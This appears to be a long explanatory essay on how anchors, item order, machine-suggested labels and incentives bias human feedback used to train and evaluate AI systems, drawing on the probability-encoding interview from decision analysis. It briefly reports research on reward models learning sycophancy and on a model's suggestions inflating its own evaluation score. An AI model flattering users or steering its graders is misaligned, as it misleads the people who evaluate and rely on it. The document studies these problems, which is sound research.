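# Designing human feedback collection to resist anchoring and motivated judgments

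## Human feedback, its biases and the probability-encoding interview

Human feedback means people's judgments of what an AI system produces, such as which of two answers is better, how helpful an answer is on a scale, or whether a reply breaks a safety rule. Developers train AI systems on these judgments and use them to decide whether a finished system is good or safe enough. Some judgments come from annotators, who are paid to label, rate or compare outputs. Others come from red-teamers, who try to make a system behave badly and then report or rate the results.

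These judgments can shift for reasons that have nothing to do with the material. A number or suggestion that people see before judging, which psychologists call an anchor, tends to pull their answers towards it. People can also lean towards the answer that benefits them. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty by putting numbers on expert judgment, ran into both problems in the 1970s and built a structured interview, called probability encoding, to reduce them. Nobody seems to have tried the whole interview on annotators, so each part we borrow needs its own justification.

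### From a judgment to a trained model

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists demonstrations, numerical ratings, critiques, comments in ordinary language, and comparisons as forms of feedback. Comparisons matter most for training. The usual reason is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers collect these preference comparisons. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, the annotator chatted with a model, received two candidate replies and rated them on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. Before training, the developers reduced each rating to which reply won, discarding the strength of the preference. Ordinary users also supply feedback, through thumbs-up buttons or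 on Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers and may declare a tie. Developers mostly hire professional annotators through vendors. A fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what the annotators saw before they chose.

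A red-team report contains a finding (this prompt produced that behaviour) and usually a rating of its severity. Someone else can often reproduce the finding, but the severity rating is as much a human judgment as any preference.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the standard three-stage method for training a language model on human comparisons. Developers first fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

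The link between a human choice and a numerical score is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

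The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both leaves every predicted choice the same, so comparisons cannot show how good an answer is in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second answer, and the label records only that preference. If both models had named the wrong person, the annotator would still have had to pick one, and the reward model would still have learned from that choice.

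Comparing two answers also cancels out an annotator's general harshness, because a harsh annotator marks both down equally. A single rating on a scale would still reflect that harshness. Neither format removes a pull towards one particular answer in a pair.

### Why more annotators do not cure a shared bias

The standard remedy for unreliable judges is to average the ratings of more judges. This reduces noise, meaning errors that vary from person to person with no common direction. If annotators rate an answer on a 100-point scale and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is 20 divided by the square root of the number of annotators. But if the screen displayed a high machine-made score before anyone answered, and this raised every rating by 8 points, the average would also rise by 8 points, however many annotators there were.

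| Annotators | Standard error of the average | Shared shift | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 | 8 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 8 | 8.1 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two. Going from 5 annotators to 100 multiplies the wage bill by twenty but removes less than a third of the error. Its main effect is misplaced confidence. If the rating without the shift would have been 60, a hundred annotators will average around 68, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 64 to 72, which excludes the right value. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and only experiments can show how far real anchors move real labels.

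The same thing happens to the reward gap. Suppose B is the better answer by 0.3, so that annotators with no shared pull would choose A 43 percent of the time. Add a shared pull of 0.5 towards A, perhaps because A is longer. The effective gap is now −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 in A's favour, and A wins 55 percent of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the fitted gap is 0.2 give or take 0.2, and a careful analyst might hesitate to conclude that A is better. With 10,000, it is 0.2 give or take 0.02, and the reward model reliably scores the worse answer higher. If the pull came from an answer's position on the screen, the developer could shuffle the order so that it favoured each answer equally often. Shuffling does not remove a pull from length, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

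Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace a small shift in preferences through the whole pipeline. The shift comes from annotators under strain, for instance after long exposure to distressing material. If a fifth of all comparisons come from annotators in that state, and it raises their chance of preferring a certain kind of reply by 15 percentage points, the preference across the dataset moves from 0.50 to 0.53 and the fitted reward gap moves from zero to about 0.12. The last stage of training can amplify this shift. In the ideal case, the odds of the model producing the favoured reply over the other grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the reference model. With λ at 0.1, that factor is about 3.3.

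Annotators who share a vendor, instructions and a schedule are also not independent. In the same paper's example, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, and they carry about as much information as 48 independent people. In the rating example, this raises the standard error for 1,000 annotators to 2.9 points, compared with the 0.6 that the simple formula gives. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has measured these correlations among preference annotators, and they present their account of strain as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The algebra holds whatever causes the shared shift.

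*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports simulations in which models learned to predict human ratings from the scores of several AI judges after the experimenters deliberately corrupted some of the human ratings. Random errors of up to 3 points did limited damage, and the models still explained more than half of the variance in ratings with 30 percent of the labels corrupted. Consistent over- or under-rating by up to 2 points hurt more, as did squeezing the ratings into a narrower range, and the share of variance explained fell below 40 percent with half the labels corrupted. Because the two figures come from different amounts of corruption, they show the direction of the difference but not its size.

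Real preference data contain possible examples of such shared biases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one, the tendency to reward answers that endorse whatever view the user's prompt signals. Annotators may find these answers more supportive or face-saving even if they don't hold the view themselves. The paper conjectures that the effect is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, a worry that Lambert credits to the researcher John Schulman. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how often certain surface features appear in the chosen and rejected answers in a dataset used to train four reward models. The frequencies differ, so a reward model could learn to use the features as shortcuts. One would expect this difference if the four models learned their preferences for these features from the dataset, but it doesn't prove that they did.

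### The interview and its idea of bias

Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, described how the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute obtained probabilities from experts. Dyer and Smith (2021), in *Innovations in the Science and Practice of Decision Analysis*, describe it as a key paper that summarised best practice from consulting work. They credit it with addressing matters that academic studies often skip, such as which uncertainties to ask about and how to win the expert's cooperation.

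*A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) gave a fuller account three years later, when the institute had become SRI International. It updated a text that Spetzler and Staël von Holstein had first written for a private client in 1973, and the US Office of Naval Research and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for later stages of the work. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments had shown how mental shortcuts distort estimates, were consultants. Most of the manual's chapter on bias is based on their work, and a report they wrote for the institute in 1975 is an appendix. The interview itself draws less on experiments. Its developers thought that most laboratory studies of the day, with their simple tasks, carried over poorly to real decisions, and they relied heavily on what had worked with clients.

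Staël von Holstein and Matheson define bias as a discrepancy, conscious or not, between a person's response and an accurate description of what that person knows. By this definition, an expert who knows little but accurately reports what they know is unbiased, even if their estimate turns out to be far off.

They sort biases by source. A motivational bias occurs when a person adjusts an answer, deliberately or not, because they see a reward in doing so. A project manager may overstate how well a new project will perform to keep its funding, while a sales manager may understate next year's sales to beat the forecast. A cognitive bias comes from how a person processes information, as when they give the latest news too much weight because it is the easiest to recall. Anchoring is a cognitive bias in which a person starts from an available value and adjusts too little.

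They also describe how a bias changes the answer, which they treat as a probability distribution, a statement of how likely each possible value is. Displacement bias moves the whole distribution up or down, as in the 8-point shift in the table. Central bias makes the distribution narrower than the person's knowledge justifies, as when somebody is sure that a value lies between 70 and 75 but has grounds only for "between 50 and 90". This is how overconfidence appears in the answer. An anchor can produce both biases at once when the person moves their estimate towards it and then states a range that stays close to it.

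The interview has five phases.

1. Motivating. The interviewer explains the task and talks openly with the expert about what might hang on the answer, including ways in which others could misuse it. Part of the message is that a probability distribution, unlike a single forecast, commits the expert to nothing.
2. Structuring. The two of them define the quantity until it passes the clairvoyance test: someone who knew all the facts could state its value without asking for clarification.
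3. Conditioning. Before asking for probabilities, the interviewer draws out evidence the expert has neglected. One device is to suppose that an extreme outcome has already happened and ask the expert to explain how it came about.
4. Encoding. The interviewer turns judgment into probabilities, taking care not to open with a likely value, since that would become an anchor. The favourite tool is a disk with an orange and a blue sector. The expert chooses between betting on the event and betting that a spin will land on orange, and the interviewer resizes the orange until the expert doesn't care which bet to take. The orange share is then the probability.
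5. Verifying. The interviewer plots the answers as a curve, looks for contradictions and offers new pairs of bets to see whether the expert really believes the result.

The manual's sample session, based on a real one, is about sales of a new machine. Early on, the marketing man gives a one in ten chance that sales will exceed 3,000 units. Later, with the disk in front of him, he gives about a 5 percent chance that sales will exceed 2,500. These answers can't both be right, because any year with sales above 3,000 also has sales above 2,500. Faced with the contradiction, he decides that one in ten was too high. A typical interview of this kind takes 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of cases the steps before encoding take longer than the encoding.

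### What changes when the judge is an annotator

Staël von Holstein and Matheson designed the interview for an expert estimating something that will later become known, such as next year's sales or the cost of maintaining an aircraft. The later answer gives the clairvoyant something to know. It also makes it possible to measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and results. If a person is well calibrated, about 20 percent of the events to which they give a probability of 20 percent should happen.

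Many annotation judgments have no later outcome to check them against. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, one user may like a detailed reply that another finds too long, and there may be no single correct preference between them. Asking which reply is better therefore fails the clairvoyant test, because a clairvoyant would have to ask "better for whom?" before answering. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also raises doubt about whether annotators hold stable preferences at all.

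Some feedback questions do have answers, such as whether a reply contains a false statement, whether a piece of code runs, or whether a red-teamer's attack works a second time. The interview's logic carries over to these fairly directly. Decision analysts have also dealt with questions that lack a known answer. In *Probability elicitation for belief networks* (2001), which covers networks of linked probabilities, Renooij observed that an expert's numbers often can't be checked against reality because nobody can observe the events. Analysts can then check only whether the numbers obey the laws of probability and whether the expert gives the same ones when asked again. These checks catch carelessness but miss a steady bias, since a person who is 8 points too high every time is perfectly consistent.

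The manual's definition of bias works better here because it doesn't require a true answer. If a rating on a pure matter of taste changes when an irrelevant number appears on the screen, at least one of the two ratings doesn't match what the annotator thinks. An experimenter can measure this shift by giving two randomly chosen groups the same items and showing the number to only one group. With the figures used earlier and 100 people in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a shift of 8 points would stand out. But when the screen shows a machine's suggested label, and the machine is often right, moving towards that label may improve the rating, and the difference between the groups can't show whether it did.

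The people making the judgments also differ. Dyer and Smith cite a 1983 review which found that experts can be extremely well calibrated on events they know, with weather forecasters the usual example, but that laboratory studies had rarely found the same in non-experts. Annotators range from specialists to people new to the subject, so results from either group may not hold for them.

Renooij judged the careful elicitation methods too slow for collecting hundreds or thousands of probabilities, and preference datasets easily reach that size. Putting the questions on a screen without an interviewer would be faster, but Staël von Holstein and Matheson found that questionnaires without an interviewer usually led to serious biases and that computer interviews almost always gave ranges that were too narrow. They advised against both except for people who had already been through an interview with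 a human interviewer.

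## How anchors enter annotation and how far they move labels

Much of what annotators see before they answer can act as an anchor: a label that a model has already filled in, an unusually bad previous item, whichever reply or rating option comes first, or an earlier rater's decision, which is often visible in review queues. The model's label deserves the most attention because developers put it there on purpose and shuffling the items doesn't remove it.

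### When a machine suggests the label

Pre-annotation means that a model proposes a label and a person accepts or corrects it. Developers hope this saves time while keeping a human check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested pre-annotation on a task with several defensible answers. They recruited 410 annotators through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and gave them excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set came from New York and dealt with health and vaccination during the pandemic. Annotators ticked whichever of 20 themes applied to an excerpt, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each of the 200 excerpts in each condition, and each annotator took part in only one condition.

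The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, below the excerpt. A third group saw the same list with a note that AI had produced it. A fourth group opened a form with GPT-4's labels already highlighted. The researchers also repeated the second group's setup with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

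The table gives the share of the model's labels that the annotators also applied, depending on how many of the five had to agree. The control column refers to GPT-4's labels.

| Annotators who applied the label | Control | GPT-4 suggestions | Llama suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The highlighted form had the strongest effect on full consensus, which rose from 8 to 38 percent. Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 without), though some of the extra time was probably spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident. Annotators failed simple comprehension checks about as often in every condition, so the suggestions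 don't seem to have stopped people from reading. One theme, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 excerpts in the control group to 19 in the group that saw the plain list.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade the models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies labels that the reference set lacks or misses labels that it contains. GPT-4 averaged .47 against the control group's majority labels and .79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were identical in both comparisons. Llama's average rose similarly, from .44 to .79. The rise varied a lot by theme. GPT-4's score went from .28 to .82 for a theme about trust in community organisations, but stayed at .81 for one about life after the pandemic, presumably because GPT-4 and the control group already agreed.

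### Learning from a suggestion or anchoring on it

This is a serious problem for grading a model, whatever the cause, because the model can raise its own score by influencing the annotators. It is harder to say whether the labels got worse. The control labels are only the majority view of five crowdworkers, and agreement was low to moderate when the researchers measured it beforehand. Someone working through 20 themes can easily overlook one, and suggestions may remind them of it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which describes a multilingual dataset of remarks that reveal something about the speaker, reports that annotators missed the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker, while a model identified it. That project showed annotators the model's labels only after they had recorded their own. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19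 social media* (2021) reports that students who received suggestions were more accurate and agreed with each other more, and that they still corrected many of the suggested labels.

How often annotators accept a model's suggestions can't distinguish learning from anchoring. Suppose 80 percent of the suggestions are right, and annotators accept 95 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. They accept 84 percent overall. Now suppose only 40 percent of the suggestions are right, and annotators accept 84 percent of them whether or not they are right. The acceptance rate is the same, but about nine in ten accepted labels are right in the first case and only four in ten in the second. Agreement among annotators doesn't help either, since they all saw the same suggestions.

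*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers. Its 2,784 participants each checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly pulled from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand, which let them control how many were wrong and in what way.

The experiment randomly varied three conditions. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the top tenth for accuracy. The researchers scored only the last seven judgments, which covered four incorrect figures and three correct ones.

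Three early errors made no difference to how people treated the rest. This counts against the idea that annotators stick with their first impression of a tool, although participants who missed the early errors could hardly have learned from them. The bonus made no difference either.

When people had to type a correction, they rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also spoiled fewer correct figures. Their raw accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent without this requirement, and a regression with controls found no difference. Beck and colleagues describe this as reduced engagement, but people may instead have become more reluctant to object without getting worse at telling right from wrong. That reluctance would lower accuracy in a queue where most suggestions were wrong and raise it where most were right.

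Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. The researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the participants at least a week before the task. People who viewed AI and automation favourably missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. The pattern held after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but some other trait may explain part of it because attitudes can't be assigned at random. The participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts, so a developer who recruits in the usual way may get a fairly trusting group of checkers.

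Participants caught 82 percent of mangled numbers and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it is unclear whether participants who misunderstood a rule accepted a wrong figure because the AI proposed it or would have written down the same figure on their own.

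In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked raters whether sentences written by Gemini models were factually accurate. They included an unassisted group and compared the ratings with labels from more careful human raters, which served as the correct answers. The interesting cases are the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. It was right on about 60 percent of these, so assisted raters saw plenty of both good and bad advice.

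Without help, raters were right on 71.3 percent of the sentences that the fact-checker got right and 61.5 percent of those it got wrong. When they saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86 percent on the sentences it got right but fell significantly on those it got wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Raters can therefore learn from an aid and anchor on it in the same batch of labels without either effect showing in the average. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they improved on the sentences the fact-checker got right (79.3 percent) and did no worse on those it got wrong (64.0 percent). A verdict alone had a weaker effect than one with reasoning or a confidence score, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong.

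These results changed with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. On the low-confidence sentences, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence now made raters less accurate overall. This may be because better raters have less to learn from a suggestion but can still be misled by its errors. On this evidence, developers should be more reluctant to show a model's verdict to specialists than to beginners.

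Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. On 122 test questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was unsure, participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent when they saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. About two-thirds of this improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. The 5.3-point rise on questions it had answered incorrectly was not significant.

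Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, which seems a little strong. People did not do worse when the model was wrong, and the fact that one gain was significant and the other was not doesn't show that the two differ. Their reading of individual cases is more suggestive, since they found that participants tended to settle on the first of the two answers and discount the second, even when it was right.

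### What came earlier in the queue

Annotators judge each item in the context of the ones before it. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024) had 1,640 annotators score customer reviews from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). Overall, annotators gave lower scores when the first few reviews were very positive and higher scores when the first few were very negative.

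Toker and colleagues call this anchoring, but the scores moved away from the early reviews, whereas annotators move towards a suggested label. A satisfied customer's review can seem lukewarm after three glowing ones. Correcting for ordinary anchoring would push the scores even further from the early reviews and make the bias worse.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) describe an annotator who scored texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). The annotator suspected that after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts lower than they otherwise would have. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the experiment. Beck and colleagues also cite their own 2024 work on hate speech labels, which found that item order affected the answers.

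In the review experiments, errors were 19 percent larger over the first five reviews than over the last five. Inexperience may explain some of this difference. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports that people who labelled attempts at social influence became faster and more confident as they worked, so a change over the course of a queue doesn't have to come from an anchor.

Toker and colleagues tried to reduce the early errors by giving people three warm-up reviews and discarding those scores. The average error, beyond what rounding to whole points makes unavoidable, was 0.58 points without a warm-up, 0.54 with three random reviews, and 0.47 when the researchers chose a moderate review, then a very negative one, then one near the middle of the scale. Roughly a third of the improvement came from having any warm-up at all. The researchers derived this sequence from food reviews,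 but it also worked on hotel reviews, where the error fell from 0.21 to 0.16. Three extra reviews add 20 percent to the work in a batch of 15 and would add only 2 percent in a batch of 150, but it's unclear from this experiment whether the benefit would last that long.

### Screen position, the rating tool and other raters

The best evidence on how position affects choices comes from websites. In August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange switched from listing equally scored answers oldest first to listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment. An older answer was up to 30 percent more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random.

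Two-way comparisons between model replies may be less vulnerable. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined human preference data in which the order of the replies was random. People chose the second reply almost exactly half of the time, which rules out a large shared preference for either position in that dataset, although some people could still favour the first reply and others the second. AI judges given the same task leaned towards the second reply, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60 percent of the time.

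The position of an option on a rating scale can also affect how often raters choose it. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes a test on an online labour market in which raters saw six verbal options in random order. They picked the first option 25 percent of the time, compared with the 17 percent or so expected if position didn't matter. Some may not have read the options, while others may have stopped at the first one that roughly fitted. A developer can't sensibly shuffle a scale from 1 to 5, but could reverse it for half of the annotators.

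Question order can affect labels as much as answer order can. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6 percent of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3 percent when it came second. Kern and colleagues then trained a small language model on labels from each of five versions of the annotation screen, and the resulting models differed in both performance and predictions. This is evidence that a layout effect can persist through training instead of averaging out as noise.

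Another rater's verdict works much like a machine's suggestion. *A Survey on the Role of Crowds in Combating Online Misinformation* (2023) notes that evidence from other raters can help or mislead people judging whether a claim is true. Beck and colleagues took their hypotheses about AI suggestions from survey research in which one person checks the code another has given a response. The checker may accept the existing code to save effort or because they trust whoever supplied it. The same could happen when a senior annotator reviews a junior one's preference labels, or when a second red-teamer confirms a severity rating in a report. It is less clear how far labels move in those settings, but if the second person can see the first rating, their agreement is weak evidence that it was right.

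### What random ordering can and cannot remove

To get a true score for each review, Toker and colleagues averaged many people's scores, with a new random order for each person. The basic reason to shuffle is that a review will sometimes follow a glowing one and sometimes a furious one, so the opposite effects on its score tend to cancel.

A simple formula shows when this works. Suppose that a person's rating mixes their own view of an item, q, with an anchor, x:

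rating = (1 − w)q + wx

Here w is the strength of the anchor, positive when ratings move towards the anchor and negative when they move away, as they did with the reviews. If x comes from the preceding items and every annotator sees the items in a new random order, the average of x is nearly the same for every item. The average ratings may then all shift, and spread out or bunch together a little, but the items are still ranked correctly.

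Each annotator needs a new shuffle of the items. If everyone receives the same shuffled list, item 6 always follows item 5, which shifts its rating in the same way each time. Even with separate shuffles, if only one person labels each item, the shift becomes random error in that label, which averages out only over many similar items.

Shuffling can also keep the previous item, which acts as an anchor, from being correlated with the content of the current one. Suppose a developer sorts red-team reports by an automated severity score. Serious reports then follow other serious reports, and they will look milder than they should if the contrast effect found in customer reviews carries over. Shuffling the reports removes this problem.

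A machine's suggestion is different because it stays attached to its item however the items are shuffled. Suppose annotators would rate an answer 60 on their own, and a model suggests 80. With w at 0.4, the average rating becomes 68. If the same model is being tested, the gap between its score and the human rating shrinks from 20 points to 12, so it looks 40 percent closer to human judgment than it is. This effect may explain part of the jump in GPT-4's F1 score, though F1 doesn't follow the formula exactly and some of the jump may reflect people learning from good suggestions.

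Randomizing the order of replies can make the estimated gap between them too small, even when it keeps position from favouring either one. Suppose that, in a Bradley-Terry model, reply A scores 0.5 higher than reply B, and being shown first adds 2 to a reply's score. A then wins 92 percent of comparisons when shown first and 18 percent when shown second, which averages to 55 percent if each order is used equally often. Without the position effect, A would win 62 percent. A developer who ignores position will therefore estimate the gap at about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Including position in the fitted model corrects this, if someone recorded which reply came first.

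Position bias can also enter before the annotator sees anything. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four AI judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries each. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the set-up. If a developer shows such verdicts to annotators as suggestions, shuffling the replies on the annotators' screens won't remove the bias caused by the order in which the judge read them. The developer would have to run the judge in both orders first and withhold the verdicts that flip.

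Shuffling items within a batch does not protect comparisons between batches. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which instances of a rhetorical pattern in research papers they found annoying. One annotator marked instances as annoying at a steady rate within each batch, but for recent papers the rate rose from 5.6 to 10.0 percent between two batches completed on different days. Because the items were in random order, such drift should affect different kinds of paper about equally, so comparisons between kinds are safer than any single rate.

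Standards can also shift for a whole population. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses votes on models that had not changed to argue that voters on the public site Arena have become harder to please. Arena lets voters answer that both replies are bad, and if everyone's standards rise, they will choose that answer more often, regardless of the order of the replies. Comparing two models in the same month is still fair, but comparing one model's "both are bad" rate from last year with another's from this year would be a mistake.

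A developer can't shuffle a suggestion away from its item, but can randomise whether it appears. Sending out a random tenth of the items without suggestions would show how far the suggestions move people, and would provide a set for grading the model that made them. Taking suggestions from a model other than the one being graded is a weaker safeguard. When Schroeder and colleagues graded Llama against GPT-4's labels, it scored .62, compared with .44 against the human control group. The two models seem to interpret the themes similarly, so suggestions from one would probably inflate the other's score.

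The annotation tool also has to record what it randomised. Beck and colleagues showed their emissions tables in random order, but their tool did not save the order each person saw. They therefore could not test whether the order mattered, even with 2,784 participants.

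## Finding and reducing motives to misreport

An annotator who gains from a particular answer has a motive to misreport, and shuffling items or hiding a machine's suggestion doesn't remove it. Staël von Holstein and Matheson intend the motivating phase of the probability-encoding interview to reveal what the expert might gain from a slanted answer, and to interest the expert enough to think hard.

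### How the interviewer looks for a motive

When experts discuss with the interviewer how other people could misuse their answers, they often fear that a boss will treat a forecast as a promise. A sales manager who says "1,000 units" may have to deliver 1,000 units. A manager who instead gives a distribution, with a 20 percent chance of sales below 800, avoids making that promise because the distribution covers bad results as well as good ones. If the expert also runs the project, the interviewer emphasizes factors outside the expert's control, such as competitors' actions. The interviewer also keeps extensive notes on record, which encourages the expert to give a balanced account.

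The manual describes three experts with different motives. One expects to lead a new weapons programme and wants it to go ahead, so he has a reason to make its cost look low. The interviewer can point out that leading a programme over budget would do little for his career. Another admits he always forecasts costs too high so that he can come in under budget. The interviewer assures him that nobody will use the answer to measure his performance, and may ask the decision maker to confirm this. The third offers to estimate a system's lifetime to within 5 percent because he thinks an expert ought to know. This motive makes his range too narrow, so the interviewer explains that even the most knowledgeable people can have wide ranges.

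The interviewer uses what they learn to shape later questions. In the manual's sample session, a marketing man says that, as a salesman, he beat his own estimates by 400 percent every year, which gives him a reason to estimate low. But he also wants management to approve the new machine, so he has a reason not to go too low. When the interviewer later asks him to bet on sales below 800 units, he balks, because management might not approve a project with that target. The interviewer then asks him to imagine that he has moved to another part of the company and is only watching, and the marketing man settles on a probability of about 20 percent. If such techniques fail, the interviewer can rephrase the questions so that the expert can't tell which answer would serve his interests or, as a last resort, drop the expert.

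An annotation project could hold a similar conversation with a few annotators before it starts, asking them what gets work rejected, which answers take longest to enter and whom they expect the results to please. The manual's reassurances would be harder to copy. An interviewer can honestly tell a project manager that nobody will grade the answer, but a vendor that drops annotators for low quality scores would have to change its scoring before saying the same. Similarly, letting annotators answer with a probability relieves the pressure to commit only if nobody later rounds the probability to yes or no and marks it against an answer key.

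### What annotators stand to gain

Paying workers per item rewards speed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic that paid most of its red-teamers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. Some of them reused a template, asking for an insulting term for X that started with Y and changing X and Y each time. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to finish more tasks. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced 80 percent of the attacks, so a few people's habits could shape the dataset, although controlling for the most prolific workers did not change the main results. In preference comparisons, the equivalent shortcut would be to pick a reply without reading both.

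Annotators who fear rejection shift their answers towards the views of whoever checks them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI tended to turn away annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers did not filter on agreement and banned only a small number of people whose work was very poor. An annotator who knows about a rule like OpenAI's has a reason to guess what the researchers think.

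Using agreement with other annotators as a quality score can penalize careful annotators. Suppose an annotator spots a subtle error in a reply and expects only 3 in 10 colleagues to notice it. If a bonus depends on matching one randomly chosen colleague, the annotator can expect to win it 30 percent of the time by reporting the error and 70 percent of the time by keeping quiet. Annotators who keep quiet to win the bonus raise measured agreement, but the developer loses reports of errors that few others would catch.

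Distressing material may also change which replies annotators reward, even without a financial incentive. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. The strain could come from the comparisons themselves, when prompts deal with abuse or suicide, or from earlier safety labelling for the same vendor. Strain from the comparisons should make preferences drift within a session as distressing prompts become more common, while strain from earlier assignments should have a delayed effect.

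This is still a hypothesis, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators. The red-teamers in the Anthropic exercise said they enjoyed the work, and its reviewers generally reported few negative emotions. But the red-teamers could choose topics they were comfortable with, the reviewers could skip conversations, and the reviewers' survey was optional. To test it properly, a developer would need each annotator's exposure history and would ideally assign distressing material at random. Otherwise, the developer could mistake the effect of different prompts for a change in the annotators.

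Strain is not a motive in the manual's sense, because the annotator sees no reward in either answer. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) defines motivational bias more broadly, to include judgments influenced by emotion or by the wish to be cautious. By that definition, an annotator who marks harmless replies as dangerous out of caution also has a motivational bias.

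### Points and prizes for finding flaws

Red-teaming contests reward people for reporting success. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, contestants had 50 minutes to attack language models, choosing from 21 tasks of varying difficulty. Seven judges scored the submissions, and the winners received a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 2,244 contestants and 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702 (42 percent, although the slides give 45.39 percent). The two highest scorers had 40 of their 45 submissions accepted.

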